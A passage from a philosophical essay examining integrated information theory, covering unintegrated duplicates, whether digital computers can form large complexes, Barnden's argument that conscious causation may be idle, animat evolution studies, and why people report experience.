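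The word "feedforward" is also used more loosely here than in unfolding. Hanson and Walker's gates never take input from a later gate, but they may take their own last value as input, which lets D keep track of the switch forever. Using an earlier version of the theory, they assign such systems a Φ of zero throughout. Under IIT 4.0, a gate that copies itself has some power over itself. The duplicate as a whole would still have a φs of zero, but its individual gates might count as minimal complexes.

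Hanson and Walker conclude that the two systems differ mathematically only in the labels for their internal states, and that no measure of consciousness should depend on labels. This is true if a system is only a set of states and the transitions between them. But an engineer would have to replace a gate and remove a wire to turn the AND/OR pair into its duplicate, not just rename its states, and a voltmeter on the first gate would then give different readings. If the original AND gate had controlled something outside the pair, she would also need an extra gate to recover its value from the new pair. IIT counts such differences because it starts from what each physical unit does to the others. Hanson and Walker recognise that IIT describes systems this way, but answer that only an axiom, not a test, could show that the difference matters to experience.

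### A computer that simulates the loops

In practice, an engineer who wanted to imitate a brain would write a program. Tononi and Koch suspected in 2014 that a computer running such a program would form many tiny complexes rather than one large one, because each element in digital circuitry has few inputs and outputs. They did not calculate this for any machine. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues did the calculation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024) for a very small stored-program computer, which keeps its program in memory so that a user can change what it does without rewiring it.

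The system that the computer simulates has four binary units, P, Q, R and S, which form a single complex with many distinctions and relations. The computer has 117 units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how it works:

1. Data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, which is the four-unit system's transition table. For four binary units the table covers 16 states.
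3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among stored values, uses the simulated state to find the next one in the table.
4. The next state waits in buffer units until the clock lets the data registers take it over.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step, and its data registers do not change in between. Apart from this difference in speed, the simulated units go through the same sequence of states as the real ones for as long as the machine runs, whereas unfolding works only for a limited number of steps.

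The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6, whatever its state. An ordinary clock is enough to bring the φs of the whole to zero, because it affects the other parts but they do not affect it. Leaving the clock out would still not produce a large complex. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, central components that most of the machine's influences pass through and that are weak points for a cut.

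The computer then simulated a different system, made of four units that follow Rule 110, a cellular automaton rule in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. This system has a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer's small complexes stayed "qualitatively similar". So two systems with the same function can have different structures, and a machine's structures can stay nearly the same when its function changes. If IIT is right, any tiny experiences the computer has are not about the system it simulates.

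### Why loops in the program do not count

In the four-unit system, P acts on Q through a connection between them. In the computer, the value in P's register helps select an entry in the table, and the result eventually reaches Q's register. The same route through the multiplexer serves every pair of registers, whether or not the corresponding units are connected. Replacing the table with one for a feedforward network would remove the simulated loops but leave all the wiring in place, including the physical loops, which are the only ones that count for IIT.

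Tononi and Koch compare this to a computer simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the machine. Functionalists can reply that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like gravity or a sum, so the comparison illustrates IIT's position without supporting it. The support has to come from the identity between experience and cause-effect structure.

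A better objection is that, even if only physical causes count, it is unclear why we should look for them at the level of single gates. IIT allows macro units, which are groups of smaller units that count as one unit with its own states and time step. Suppose we group each data register with the circuits that update it, and look only at every eighth update. The four groups then seem to follow the same table as P, Q, R and S, and it is not obvious why their cause-effect structure should differ. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, Chalmers has publicly asked why ordinary computer architectures could not be conscious under IIT.

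Proponents answer that a group of units counts as a macro unit only if it has power over itself as an integrated whole, however useful someone finds the grouping. Marshall and colleagues report that the groups in the computer that meet this standard do not correspond to the simulated units, and that the bottlenecks remain at coarser grains. They adopt the standard because they think a whole with integrated power should not be made of parts that lack it. But the theory's conclusion about computers then depends on this requirement as well as on the wiring. Without the requirement, one could perhaps group the 117 units to recover the structure of the original four, and the duplicate would then be conscious in the same way.

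Extending the result from this small machine to computers in general relies on an argument about architecture. Marshall and colleagues point out that the design can be enlarged to simulate a system of any size and still keep its bottlenecks. Findlay and colleagues say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate our behaviour neuron by neuron without replicating our experience. Nobody has done the calculation for a commercial chip. Graphics processors, which run much of today's AI, carry out thousands of operations at once and resemble the 117-unit machine much less than a textbook computer does. But they still have clocks and fetch data from memory, so proponents have reason to expect the same result.

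The AI systems this verdict would apply to have changed greatly since 2014, when Tononi and Koch's examples were a chess program, a quiz-show winner and phones that answered spoken questions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) describes systems that can profess friendship, understanding and empathy, and that are becoming more autonomous and behaving more convincingly. These abilities do not make them functional duplicates of a human being. In the paper's illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which theories one trusts as on how one reads the evidence.

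Proponents of IIT would stay near the bottom of that range even if the behaviour became perfect. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) describes a world without conscious beings, in which AI on digital computers performs every task at least as well as people do. According to IIT, nothing in such a world would mean anything, because there would be no one for whom it could have meaning.

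### Hardware that might be different

The verdict does not cover every artificial system, because IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense that people are. The most likely candidates are neuromorphic chips, whose physical components imitate neurons and their connections. These components work in parallel, respond to events as they happen and adapt locally. If one artificial neuron in such a chip excites another, the two can have an actual connection, as P and Q do.

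Marshall and colleagues leave the question open because they cannot yet do the calculation. The bottlenecks that keep an ordinary computer from forming a large complex also allow shortcuts in calculating its φs. Without bottlenecks, they would have to search through an enormous number of states, cuts and groupings. They propose to develop approximations, check them on small networks for which exact values are available, and then analyse a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system. They also plan to make both systems slightly random, as the revised version of the theory requires.

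They list several possible results. The chip might have very little cause-effect power over itself, like the ordinary computer. It might have a rich structure resembling that of the system it simulates, in which case copying the behaviour on this hardware would come close to copying the experience. Or it might have a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates. According to IIT, a neuromorphic duplicate of the woman could then pull its hand off the radiator and complain of pain while having a quite different experience.

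## Does a duplicate that behaves the same show that consciousness is idle?

An unfeeling duplicate of the woman at the radiator would not show that her own pain played no part in her movement, because a cause need not be the only thing that could have produced its effect. Someone who walks to work might have arrived at the same time by bus, but walking is still how she got there. The duplicate shows that heat can lead to a withdrawn hand without integration, though the process in the woman's brain may still depend on integration.

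### The state and how it came about

The computer scientist John Barnden (2024), in *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*, gives a more careful argument, which would apply to the woman's brain even if nobody could build a duplicate:

1. The state that a process has reached, perhaps with some conditions elsewhere in the organism, is a full cause of whatever the process then does outside itself.
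2. Any other pattern of causation that led to the same state would have had the same effect.
3. So a full account of the effect need not mention the pattern of causation that actually led to the state.
4. According to theories such as IIT, a process is conscious only if its causation has a particular pattern.
5. So a full account of the effect need not mention that the process was conscious.

The woman's arm moves because neurons send signals to its muscles, and the muscles respond to those signals however they arose. If a surgeon had used an electrode to make the same neurons fire in the same order, her arm would have moved in the same way. The argument also applies over a stretch of time, since any causes that produced the same sequence of states would have had the same sequence of effects.

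Barnden compares a conscious process to a storm that contains a tornado. We can say that the storm destroyed a house even if only the tornado touched it. The storm is a full cause of the damage but not a minimal one, because the tornado alone would have been enough. We can also leave out whatever in the storm produced the tornado, since an identical tornado with another origin would have done the same damage. Barnden accepts that a conscious process, taken as a whole, has effects outside itself, but he argues that those effects have a smaller full cause, which does not include the causation inside the process.

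Barnden does not deny that earlier states are causes too. If state A causes state B, and B causes an effect Z outside the process, then A is an indirect cause of Z. In this sense, the radiator's heat is a cause of the arm's movement. But he distinguishes A from A's *causing* of B, and argues that only A and B, not the causing, belong to the chain that leads to Z.

In the loop of two gates, the lamp is connected to gate B. If the switch is at 0 and the gates start with A at 0 and B at 1, the lamp goes on and off at alternate ticks. Someone could disconnect the gates from each other and set both by hand at every tick, following a list of the values they would have had. The lamp would blink as before, even though neither gate would affect the other and φs would be zero.

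Barnden uses a similar thought experiment to argue that causation matters to consciousness. If it did not, one could load a brain's successive states into separate, unconnected units and still have a conscious process, which he finds very hard to believe. He compares this series of states to the moving shadow of a flagpole, whose earlier positions do not cause its later ones. The thought experiment supports theories like IIT, but it also raises a difficulty for them, because the loaded states would have the same effects on anything connected to them.

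The same argument applies to several of IIT's rivals. According to global workspace theories, information becomes conscious when a central workspace broadcasts it to many parts of the brain. The states that the broadcast produces then fully cause what the person does next, and they would do so even if something other than a broadcast had produced them. Barnden also discusses a type of higher-order thought theory on which Sally consciously hopes to be rich only if that hope directly causes her to believe that she has it. Inferring the hope from her habit of buying lottery tickets is not enough. Yet what she does next seems to depend on the hope and the belief, not on how one led to the other.

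### Why identity is no protection

Identifying pain with a brain event blocks Huxley's argument, but IIT's identity claim does not block Barnden's, though IIT's proponents might expect it to. IIT identifies experience with a structure of causal powers, not with the state of the neurons that send signals to the arm. According to Barnden's argument, that state is a cause of the arm's movement, but the pattern of causation that led to the state is not. If being conscious simply is having that pattern, then by the same argument consciousness is not a cause of the movement either.

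A theory that treats consciousness as distinct from the pattern, but always present along with it, is no less vulnerable to Barnden's argument. The exclusion argument threatens only theories on which mental properties are distinct from physical ones, so the usual defence is to say that the mental is physical. That defence does not help against Barnden's argument, because it contrasts a physical state with the causation that produced it, which is also physical.

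### What the argument takes for granted

Barnden calls his argument a challenge rather than a refutation, and its conclusion is narrower than it may seem. An alarm clock that rings when its hands reach seven would also have rung if someone had pushed the hands there. By Barnden's reasoning, a full account of the ringing need not mention the gears. This is true in the sense that the gears affect the bell only by moving the hands. But nobody would call the gears idle, because without them the hands would not have reached seven.

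The argument takes the states as given. How they came about can't then make any further difference, because whatever difference it made is already in the states. Barnden himself grants that the causation inside a process matters in the basic sense that it leads to one sequence of states rather than another. That may be all the influence a proponent of IIT needs. If the integrated process in the woman's brain had not occurred, her neurons might have been in a different state and her hand might have stayed on the radiator.

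So a proponent can accept the argument up to its third step and still hold that the pattern of causation has effects. But IIT ties consciousness to the integration of the links in a brain, and the individual links could affect which states occur without their integration doing so. A process might move an arm through its many connections, and the fact that they form an integrated whole might be as irrelevant to the movement as the soprano's word is to the broken glass.

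### Cutting the loop

The loop and its lamp are simple enough to test this on. The table shows what the lamp does with and without the link from B to A for two starting states. It also includes one case in which the switch stays at 1. The values of φs follow the rules of IIT 4.0.

| Start | Switch | Link from B to A | Lamp at ticks 0 to 4 | φs in ibits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 1 | 0 | in place | on, off, on, off, on | 2 |
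| A 0, B 1 | 0 | cut | on, off, off, off, off | 0 |
| A 0, B 0 | 0 | in place | off throughout | 2 |
| A 0, B 0 | 0 | cut | off throughout | 0 |
| A 0, B 1 | 1 | in place | on, off, off, on, on | 2 |

When B starts at 1 and the switch is at 0, cutting the link stops the lamp from blinking and reduces φs from 2 to 0. So in this system, the behaviour depends on a connection that integration also requires. This remains true even though a row of copying gates, or a person with a list, could have kept another lamp blinking.

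However, the gates' rules already explain the whole lamp column. Before the cut, A takes the value of B XOR x, and afterwards it takes the value of x. Anyone who knows these rules and the starting values can predict the lamp at every tick without using integrated information. φs also depends only on the gates' rules and their present state, so no experimenter could change φs without changing one or the other. No experiment can therefore test whether φs makes a difference of its own.

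A quantity can be useful in explanations even if it depends entirely on what a system's parts are doing. The temperature of a pan of water depends entirely on what its molecules are doing, but it explains why an egg sets, however the individual molecules happen to move. Integration could help explain behaviour in the same way, if behaviour varied with it across many different arrangements of the parts.

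In the table, the lamp's behavior does not vary with φs. If both gates start at 0, the same cut lowers φs from 2 to 0, but the lamp stays dark throughout. With the switch at 1, φs is still 2, but the lamp blinks half as often. The recoded loop, built by Hanson and Walker's method, has a φs of 0, but its lamp always matches the original's.

The presence of a loop, a simpler feature than integration, does help explain the lamp's blinking. If nobody touches the switch and no gate can affect its own later values, directly or through other gates, the circuit will settle down once the last change has passed through it. If the lamp is still blinking long after that, there must be a loop somewhere behind it, whatever kinds of gates the circuit contains. This is a useful explanation at a coarser level than the rules of individual gates. But a loop need not integrate the whole circuit. In the recoded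 version, each gate takes its own last value as an input, and these two small loops are enough to keep the lamp blinking.

Two gates are a poor model of a brain, and φs may be a better guide to behaviour in larger systems. The cut shows that the link from B to A affects the lamp, but it gives no reason to think that the lamp responds to integration as such.

### Power that stays inside

IIT's proponents accept that φs can vary while behaviour stays the same, and they did not design it to predict behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three small machines that could each run a tollbooth. Each machine has three binary units and cycles through eight states, advancing one state whenever someone inserts a valid coin. On the eighth coin, it opens the gate and starts again.

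The three machines go through their cycles in step, but their units are wired differently, so the same stage of the count generally corresponds to a different pattern of on and off units in each. Albantakis and colleagues analyse all three in the same pattern, just after the first coin. One machine is a complex with six distinctions, many relations, a φs of 2 ibits and a Φ of 21.01 ibits. Another is also a complex with a φs of 2 ibits, but its Φ is only 3.64 ibits. In the remaining machine, one unit influences the other two, but neither influences it. This machine has a φs of zero and splits into three tiny complexes.

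According to IIT, these machines differ in what they experience, if they have anything that deserves to be called experience, but a driver with eight coins could never tell them apart. The wiring inside each machine still counts the coins, but knowing how rich the machine's cause-effect structure is would not help anyone predict when the gate will open.

Under IIT, a system can be far more conscious than its behaviour suggests. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the theory seems to imply that a simple circuit for decoding Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors in data, would be far more conscious than a human being if it were large enough. He thinks a theory with this consequence must be wrong. Tononi replied with a defence of what he called "the conscious grid". In his view, neither dull nor clever behaviour is evidence of how rich a system's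 experience is.

Under integrated information theory, a system can be conscious even if it does nothing. Albantakis and colleagues write that a system in a fixed point, a state that leads only to itself, is dynamically "dead" but may be "phenomenally quite 'alive'". The loop with both gates at 0 is a small example.

Somebody could still interfere to tell the silent loop from the cut loop, which also stays dark. If she set gate B to 1 for one tick, the intact loop would start blinking and never stop, while the cut one would flash once and go dark again. But if nobody interferes, the silent loop's power has no effect on the lamp, and according to IIT the loop still has whatever experience it has.

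A duplicate that behaves the same shows that the causal power IIT guarantees to every experience is not enough to give that experience a role in behaviour. Some experiences could come and go with no outward effect. This differs from Huxley's epiphenomenalism because, in IIT, an experience consists of causal powers. Proponents also claim that people, and not their neurons, cause their willed actions. To defend that claim, they need a further argument that connects a system's power over itself with what its body does.

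### When a causing is itself a cause

Barnden avoids the conclusion of his own argument by rejecting its first premise. He proposes that there is "meta-causation", in which one thing's causing another is itself a cause or an effect. In his example, John makes Mary cry, and this angers Mary's mother. She might be angry simply because Mary is crying, which is an ordinary chain of causes. Or she might be angry that John *made* Mary cry, in which case she would not have been angry if an onion had made Mary cry.

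The mother stands for the brain mechanism that moves the arm, Mary's crying for the state of the neurons that send signals to it, and John's action for the causation that put the neurons in that state. If this causation can act on the arm mechanism directly, how the state came about matters after all. For consciousness to matter, the causings would have to act together as a pattern and not just one by one. Barnden suggests that further meta-causings might bind them into a pattern made up entirely of causes, but he says that this needs more work.

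The example of the angry mother makes the proposal look more ordinary than it is. She can respond to what John did because she saw it or heard about it, so light or sound carried the information to her separately. If an arm mechanism received a separate signal about how its input had arisen, that signal would just be another state, and Barnden's original argument would apply to it. He needs the causing itself to have an effect without such a signal. He acknowledges that his everyday examples only clarify the idea, and that the causings in a brain would have to act at some detailed physical level.

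This would mean that the lamp's response could depend on whether A or a person had set B to 1, even if the circuit's present physical state were the same. Nothing in ordinary electronics suggests such an effect. Barnden concedes that meta-causation may seem to fit badly with modern physics, but he replies that no experiment has shown known physics to be complete inside the relevant parts of a conscious brain. He suggests that the effect might lie in quantum processes, the chemistry of synapses or electromagnetic fields, but he has no hypothesis yet about which.

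Meta-causation also raises a conceptual difficulty for IIT. Barnden finds that some philosophical accounts of causation, such as those on which causes are facts or events, could accommodate it fairly easily. He sees more trouble for accounts that define causes by what would have happened otherwise, because a causing would then be a counterfactual that depends on another counterfactual. IIT's account is of this second kind, since it measures causal power by what follows when an experimenter sets a system to different states.

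The cut loop suggests that nested counterfactuals are not the main obstacle. We can coherently say that if A had not depended on B, the lamp would have been dark at tick 2, but this is because B's value would have been different. Meta-causation requires the lamp to differ even when B's value is the same. IIT's mathematics cannot represent this, because a transition probability matrix gives the probability of each next state based on the present state alone. Proponents could add the causings to the description of the state, but they would then have to rebuild the theory on a new kind of unit.

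Even then, a conscious intention might have the wrong effects. Barnden imagines an animal that consciously intends to swing its tail to the right. Meta-causation would let the causation within its conscious process influence its body directly, but would not ensure that the tail swings that way.

### A cause that the equations leave out

In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) want to give consciousness a causal role without adding any new force to physics. They complain that theories of consciousness often describe a system's internal structure in detail without explaining how the structure helps produce behaviour, which they say makes it "theoretically ineffective".

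Their remedy starts from an asymmetry. The equation force equals mass times acceleration can be solved for any of its three quantities. But pushing a trolley harder changes its acceleration, while it is difficult to change the push by changing the acceleration. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi conclude that physical laws describe how states follow one another, while causal claims add information about which changes can be used to bring about others. They call these two ways of describing a system the physical stance and the causal stance. In the physical stance, physical states can therefore determine all later physical states, but this doesn't settle which things are causes.

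They propose a mechanism, the Dual-Laws Model, in which a whole could act on its parts:

1. Neurons form networks, and each network computes a function.
2. A list selects some of these functions and puts them in order, which defines an equation that they should satisfy. For example, two functions might have to give the same result in either order.
3. The system measures the error, meaning how far the functions are from satisfying the equation.
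4. Feedback adjusts the neurons and synapses in the selected networks to reduce the error.
5. Other circuits change the list from time to time, according to a rule of their own.

The cause is a change in the equation, and the effects are changes in individual neurons. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi regard this as causation from whole to parts, because a function belongs to a network as a whole and the network consists of the neurons that the feedback adjusts. This has an advantage over φs. An experimenter could in principle change the list, but not φs, while leaving the adjustable neurons as they were, and then see whether those neurons changed state.

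It is less clear that the whole causes the change to the list. The circuits that change it are made of neurons, so a critic could describe the same events as one group of neurons acting on another. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi acknowledge that without the asymmetry between cause and effect, nothing distinguishes their model from an ordinary single-level one in which each physical state determines the next. They regard this as proof that the model respects physics. But it also means that the mental cause appears only in the causal description, and the sequence of states offers no further evidence to someone who doubts that this description adds anything.

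They also contrast their approach with IIT, whose idea of causation they say differs from accounts based on intervention. They overstate this contrast, since Albantakis and colleagues calculate all their probabilities from interventions. IIT's difficulty is that its summary of those interventions may be irrelevant to behaviour.

Accepting the Dual-Laws Model would mean giving up much of IIT. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi consider this kind of feedback control necessary for consciousness, treat consciousness as either present or absent, and expect it to disappear when the control stops. Under their model, a system in a fixed state with no such control operating could not be conscious, however much causal power it had over itself.

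They also distinguish consciousness from the action of the whole on its parts. That action helps to generate consciousness, which then affects behaviour indirectly by changing the list, much as a shift of attention might. Their model assumes this influence, so it describes how consciousness could have effects but gives no independent reason to think that it does. Since it would be hard to intervene on such lists in a living brain, they suggest building the mechanism in simulations or robots. But for any fixed length of time, a large enough circuit without feedback could make a robot behave the same way, and by their criterion the circuit would not be conscious.

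## If integration is dispensable, why would it evolve?

Natural selection acts on what animals do and the resources they use to do it. If a gull with an unintegrated brain found as much food as one with an integrated brain, using the same resources, selection could not favor either bird. Hanson and Walker conclude from their duplicates that Φ has "no inherent evolutionary benefits", because it depends on how an organism represents a computation internally, not on which computation it performs. In *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*, Barnden likewise argues that evolution could not have selected a conscious pattern of causation in itself, only useful effects of processes that happen to have the pattern.

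Tononi and Koch write that IIT takes "no position on the function of experience as such", and they compare this to physics, which doesn't explain what mass or charge is for. But they think the theory can explain why consciousness evolved. Brains have a limited number of cells and connections, and within those limits an integrated network can perform more functions than a set of separate modules. If there is room for only ten gates, a one-way circuit that needs a hundred to match a loop of two will not fit.

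### Crossing a maze

In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues tested whether integration increases as simulated creatures called animats adapt. Each animat had 12 binary units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that could serve as memory. It had to get through a series of walls with one door in each. A sensor indicated whether the next door was to the right, but only while the animat was in a doorway, so the animat had to remember the signal to use it after moving on.

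Edlund and colleagues ran 64 separate evolutions, each starting from random genomes and running for 50,000 generations with a population of 300 animats. An animat's score depended on how far it got in ten attempts at the maze, and its expected number of offspring was proportional to its score, up to a maximum of ten. The three best animats normally also passed into the next generation unchanged. A new maze replaced the old one every 100 generations so that the animats could not adapt to a single layout.

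The measure of integration came from an early version of IIT. It compares how much a set of units' present state reveals about its previous state when the set is considered as a whole and when its parts are considered separately. Across the 64 runs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.937 with final fitness, where 1 would mean that both put the runs in the same order. A simpler measure, how well the sensors predicted the motors, had a correlation of only 0.63.

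Memory explains part of this result. No animat scored above 70 percent of the maximum without using the door signal, and the runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. But if integration had been unrelated to fitness within each group, the correlation would have been at most about 0.75.

The measure may not capture what IIT now identifies with experience. Edlund and colleagues calculated it from the states the animats went through in the maze, whereas IIT 4.0 relies on interventions. The most integrated set of units usually contained only sensors and motors. Later versions of the theory would exclude any such set, because the other units cannot affect a sensor directly. The correlation may therefore largely reflect how well the fitter animats coordinated sensing with movement.

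### Catching falling blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used the Φ of IIT 3.0, which is closer to the current measure. They calculated it from each animat's full transition table and averaged it over the states the animat entered during its task. These animats had two sensors, two motors and four internal units, all binary. Only the internal units could belong to a complex.

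The task resembled the game Tetris. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. Its two sensors had a gap between them, so only blocks at least three units wide could cover both at once. Each generation had 100 animats, and each animat faced 128 blocks. An animat's fitness was the share of blocks it handled correctly, and its chance of reproducing rose exponentially with fitness. Albantakis and colleagues ran 50 evolutions of 60,000 generations for each of four versions of the task.

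| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Runs ending with a perfect score | Perfect animats with Φ = 0 | Best score with Φ = 0 | Average correlation of Φ with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 7 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 6 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | – | 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | – | 89.8% | 0.50 |

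An animat can tell a block of size 1 from one of size 3 by whether both sensors are ever on together, though it still needs some memory to track the block's direction. To distinguish sizes 3 to 6, it has to combine information from at least three time steps. Integration mattered more as the demands on memory grew. In the hardest version, all eight runs that ended above 90 percent produced integrated animats, and the best reached 97.7 percent.

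In the two easier versions, however, 13 of the 35 perfect animats had no integration. One lineage became integrated as its fitness rose, then lost its integration, and its fitness jumped at the same time. Other successful animats were only slightly integrated, including one with a perfect score and an average Φ of 0.10.

Albantakis and colleagues also made the easiest version harder by disabling one sensor. The animats then had to rely more on memory and evolved higher Φ on average. Yet one of the four best animats, which each handled 126 of the 128 blocks correctly, had no integrated complex. Other animals can also make an environment more demanding. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports that animats evolved in groups had significantly lower Φ when their fitness did not depend on their interactions with others.

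These simulations support the claim that integration helps small networks with tasks that need memory. They do not show that integration is indispensable, even at that size. Albantakis and colleagues cannot rule out that an unintegrated network with four internal units could solve the hardest version of the task.

### What selection favoured

A property can spread because it is useful or because it accompanies something useful. Blood is red because it contains haemoglobin, which selection favoured for carrying oxygen, not for its colour. Similarly, the economy argument explains why brains became integrated, but it does not show that selection favoured integration itself.

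Integration is more closely tied to the benefit than redness is. According to Albantakis and colleagues, connected units can together perform functions that none of them performs alone, without additional units. Loops among them can also preserve information for longer than a short one-way chain can. But an animat can have memory without integration. Twelve of the 13 perfect animats with no integration shared a design in which each of two internal units fed back to itself. Selection rewarded correct catches and avoidances, and integration was one way to achieve them.

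If economy depended only on the number of units, integration would have no advantage wherever Hanson and Walker's duplicates exist, because the duplicates need no extra units. Hanson and Walker accept that feedback generally goes with efficiency, so a defender of the economy argument could treat the duplicates as exceptions, or look for something other than units that they need more of.

### Wires and errors

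Nerve fibres take up space and energy, so one obvious consideration is how many connections each version needs. Counting each input to a gate as one connection, the AND/OR pair has four and its unintegrated duplicate has three. The system with two XNOR gates and an XOR gate must have at least six, while its duplicate has three. In the loop of gates A and B, however, the original needs three, including the one from the switch, and the recoded version needs four. Selection for fewer connections would therefore favour the unintegrated version in the first two cases and the integrated one in the third.

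An animal's body also constrains how its brain can encode states. The eyes and muscles connect to particular neurons, so a brain with a different encoding might need extra cells to translate incoming and outgoing signals. Hanson and Walker note that their examples have only one input signal, so the environment does not favour any particular encoding. An animal with many senses and muscles may have far fewer suitable encodings. This could restore some of integration's advantage, though one of those encodings might still be unintegrated.

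Robustness is harder to assess. Suppose a stray voltage briefly flips the lamp's gate. In the original loop, the lamp is then wrong at every other tick. In the recoded version, it is wrong at every tick from then on. In the unfolded circuit, it is wrong only once, because the lamp's gate does not use its own last value and no other gate copies that value. The integrated loop is wrong less often than one unintegrated system and more often than the other, so resistance to this kind of error does not depend simply on integration.

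### Changing tasks and learning

In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) found better evidence that integration helps when the environment changes. They added blocks of new sizes to a task that both integrated and unintegrated animats already performed perfectly. When the new blocks fitted the old rules, the integrated animats lost less fitness, recovered faster and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. They report no such advantage when the changes were neutral or reversed the old rules. The integrated animats also had many irreducible mechanisms, so the benefit may have come from having more functions rather than from integration.

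Lineages that adapt quickly may outlast others if conditions change often, even though this ability doesn't help an animal before a change occurs. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that integration is one source of this flexibility. Among all the animats that performed perfectly in the easiest version of their task, those with integration had 341 different transition tables and 332 patterns of behaviour, while those without had 60 and 44. A mutation in an integrated animat was therefore more likely to change how the animat worked without lowering its score, which gives a population more variants to draw on when conditions change.

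This kind of advantage need not benefit the individual. Barnden allows that conscious mechanisms might be easier for mutation to produce or preserve, even if an unconscious alternative would serve each animal just as well. In the easiest task, though, the greater variety of integrated solutions did not make them evolve more often. Seven of the 13 perfect runs ended without integration.

The animats' genomes fixed their connections, so these simulations do not show whether integration helps an animal learn during its life. Edlund and colleagues point out that a reward signal could have adjusted their animats' gates, but they did not use one. Learning gives a brain some reason to have loops, because information about an action's results has to get back to the connections that produced the action. But many small, separate loops might be enough for that, and they would not make the whole brain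 a single complex.

### Matching the environment

If evolution shapes a brain's connections, they should reflect the world the brain lives in. In the best animat on the hardest block task, two internal units together constrained the network's next state in a way associated with moving right. Albantakis and colleagues suggest an observer could interpret this mechanism as "keep going right". The mechanism's causes and effects all lie inside the animat, but it has come to correspond to something useful outside.

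Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, propose a way to measure such correspondence. In their view, a stimulus does not put meaning into a brain. It triggers a state, and the brain's own connections determine what that state means. They measure how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of a group of units with a triggering coefficient:

t = log₂(p / q) ÷ log₂(1 / q)

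Here p is the probability of the state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli. Suppose q is ¼. If the stimulus always produces the state, t is 1. If it does so half the time, t is ½, and if it leaves the probability at ¼, t is 0.

Mayner and colleagues use these coefficients to find the part of the Φ-structure that a stimulus triggers. They combine these parts over a representative sequence of stimuli and measure the total richness, which they call perceptual differentiation. A brain adapted to forests should score higher on forest scenes than on stimuli that mean little to it.

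This could explain how an experience that consists only of a brain's power over itself comes to fit the outside world. But it assumes that evolution, development and learning have already shaped an integrated brain. An unintegrated duplicate would catch the same blocks, even though it had no Φ-structure of the whole for them to trigger. Better matching would therefore lead selection to favour integration only if it improved behaviour or reduced the resources that behaviour requires, which brings back the economy argument.

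### Where an intention came from

Barnden raises a further difficulty about brains that contain both conscious and unconscious processes. Suppose the mechanism that moves a limb evolved to carry out conscious intentions. If an unconscious process puts the neurons that drive this mechanism into the same state, the limb will move in the same way. Barnden thinks this could happen often, since people seem to do complicated things unconsciously, as when a driver realises he has been steering competently but can't remember attending to the road. If conscious intentions are better, perhaps because they involve more careful reasoning, an animal that can't tell them from unconscious ones is at a disadvantage.

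Evolution might have added a special signal to mark conscious intentions, but then the brain would need some way to detect when it was conscious. Under IIT, this would be especially hard because the limb mechanism receives only the signals that neurons actually send, while a Φ-structure also depends on what silent neurons could do. Barnden suggests that an incidental difference might be enough, for example if conscious processes happened to produce stronger activity.

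The difficulty seems less serious if conscious intentions are better because more careful reasoning produced them. The limb mechanism would then need only a signal of how well supported an intention is, and would not have to detect consciousness. An unconscious process could send the same signal when its reasoning was careful. Selection could therefore favour brains that act on well-supported intentions, whether or not integrated neurons produced them.

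## Can integration explain why people report experience?

Like the woman at the radiator, her unfeeling duplicate says that its palm hurts. If asked, it adds that the pain throbs, that it is certainly conscious, and that it can't see how a mere mechanism could feel anything. It is not very surprising that a machine can copy her movement, since a thermostat also responds to heat, but the duplicate's reports are more troubling. We normally assume that people describe their feelings because they have them, so if integration explains any behaviour, it ought to explain these reports.

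### Judging that one is conscious

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, called the general form of this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. The woman's neurons drive the muscles she speaks with, and they also seem to carry out the judgement behind her words. A neuroscientist could then in principle explain why she judges and says that she is conscious without mentioning consciousness. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, so in his view such an explanation really does leave it out. Yet she seems to know that she is conscious, and it would be odd if her consciousness played no part in explaining why she believes she has it.

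In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers counts reportability among the "easy" problems. Once we have explained how a system performs the function of reporting, nothing about the reporting remains to be explained. The hard problem is why performing any function should come with experience.

Illusionists, who hold that conscious experience as we usually think of it is an illusion, use similar reasoning against experience itself. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* concludes that the most defensible version of their argument threatens only our justification for believing in experience. That is still a serious threat to IIT, because its axioms are judgements about experience and a feedforward duplicate of an IIT proponent would write down the same axioms.

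IIT's identity claim removes the paradox as Chalmers states it. If pain is a Φ-structure, and the neurons' rules and present state determine that structure, an account of the neurons can include the pain without using the word, just as an account of a boiling pan that mentions only H₂O molecules includes the water.

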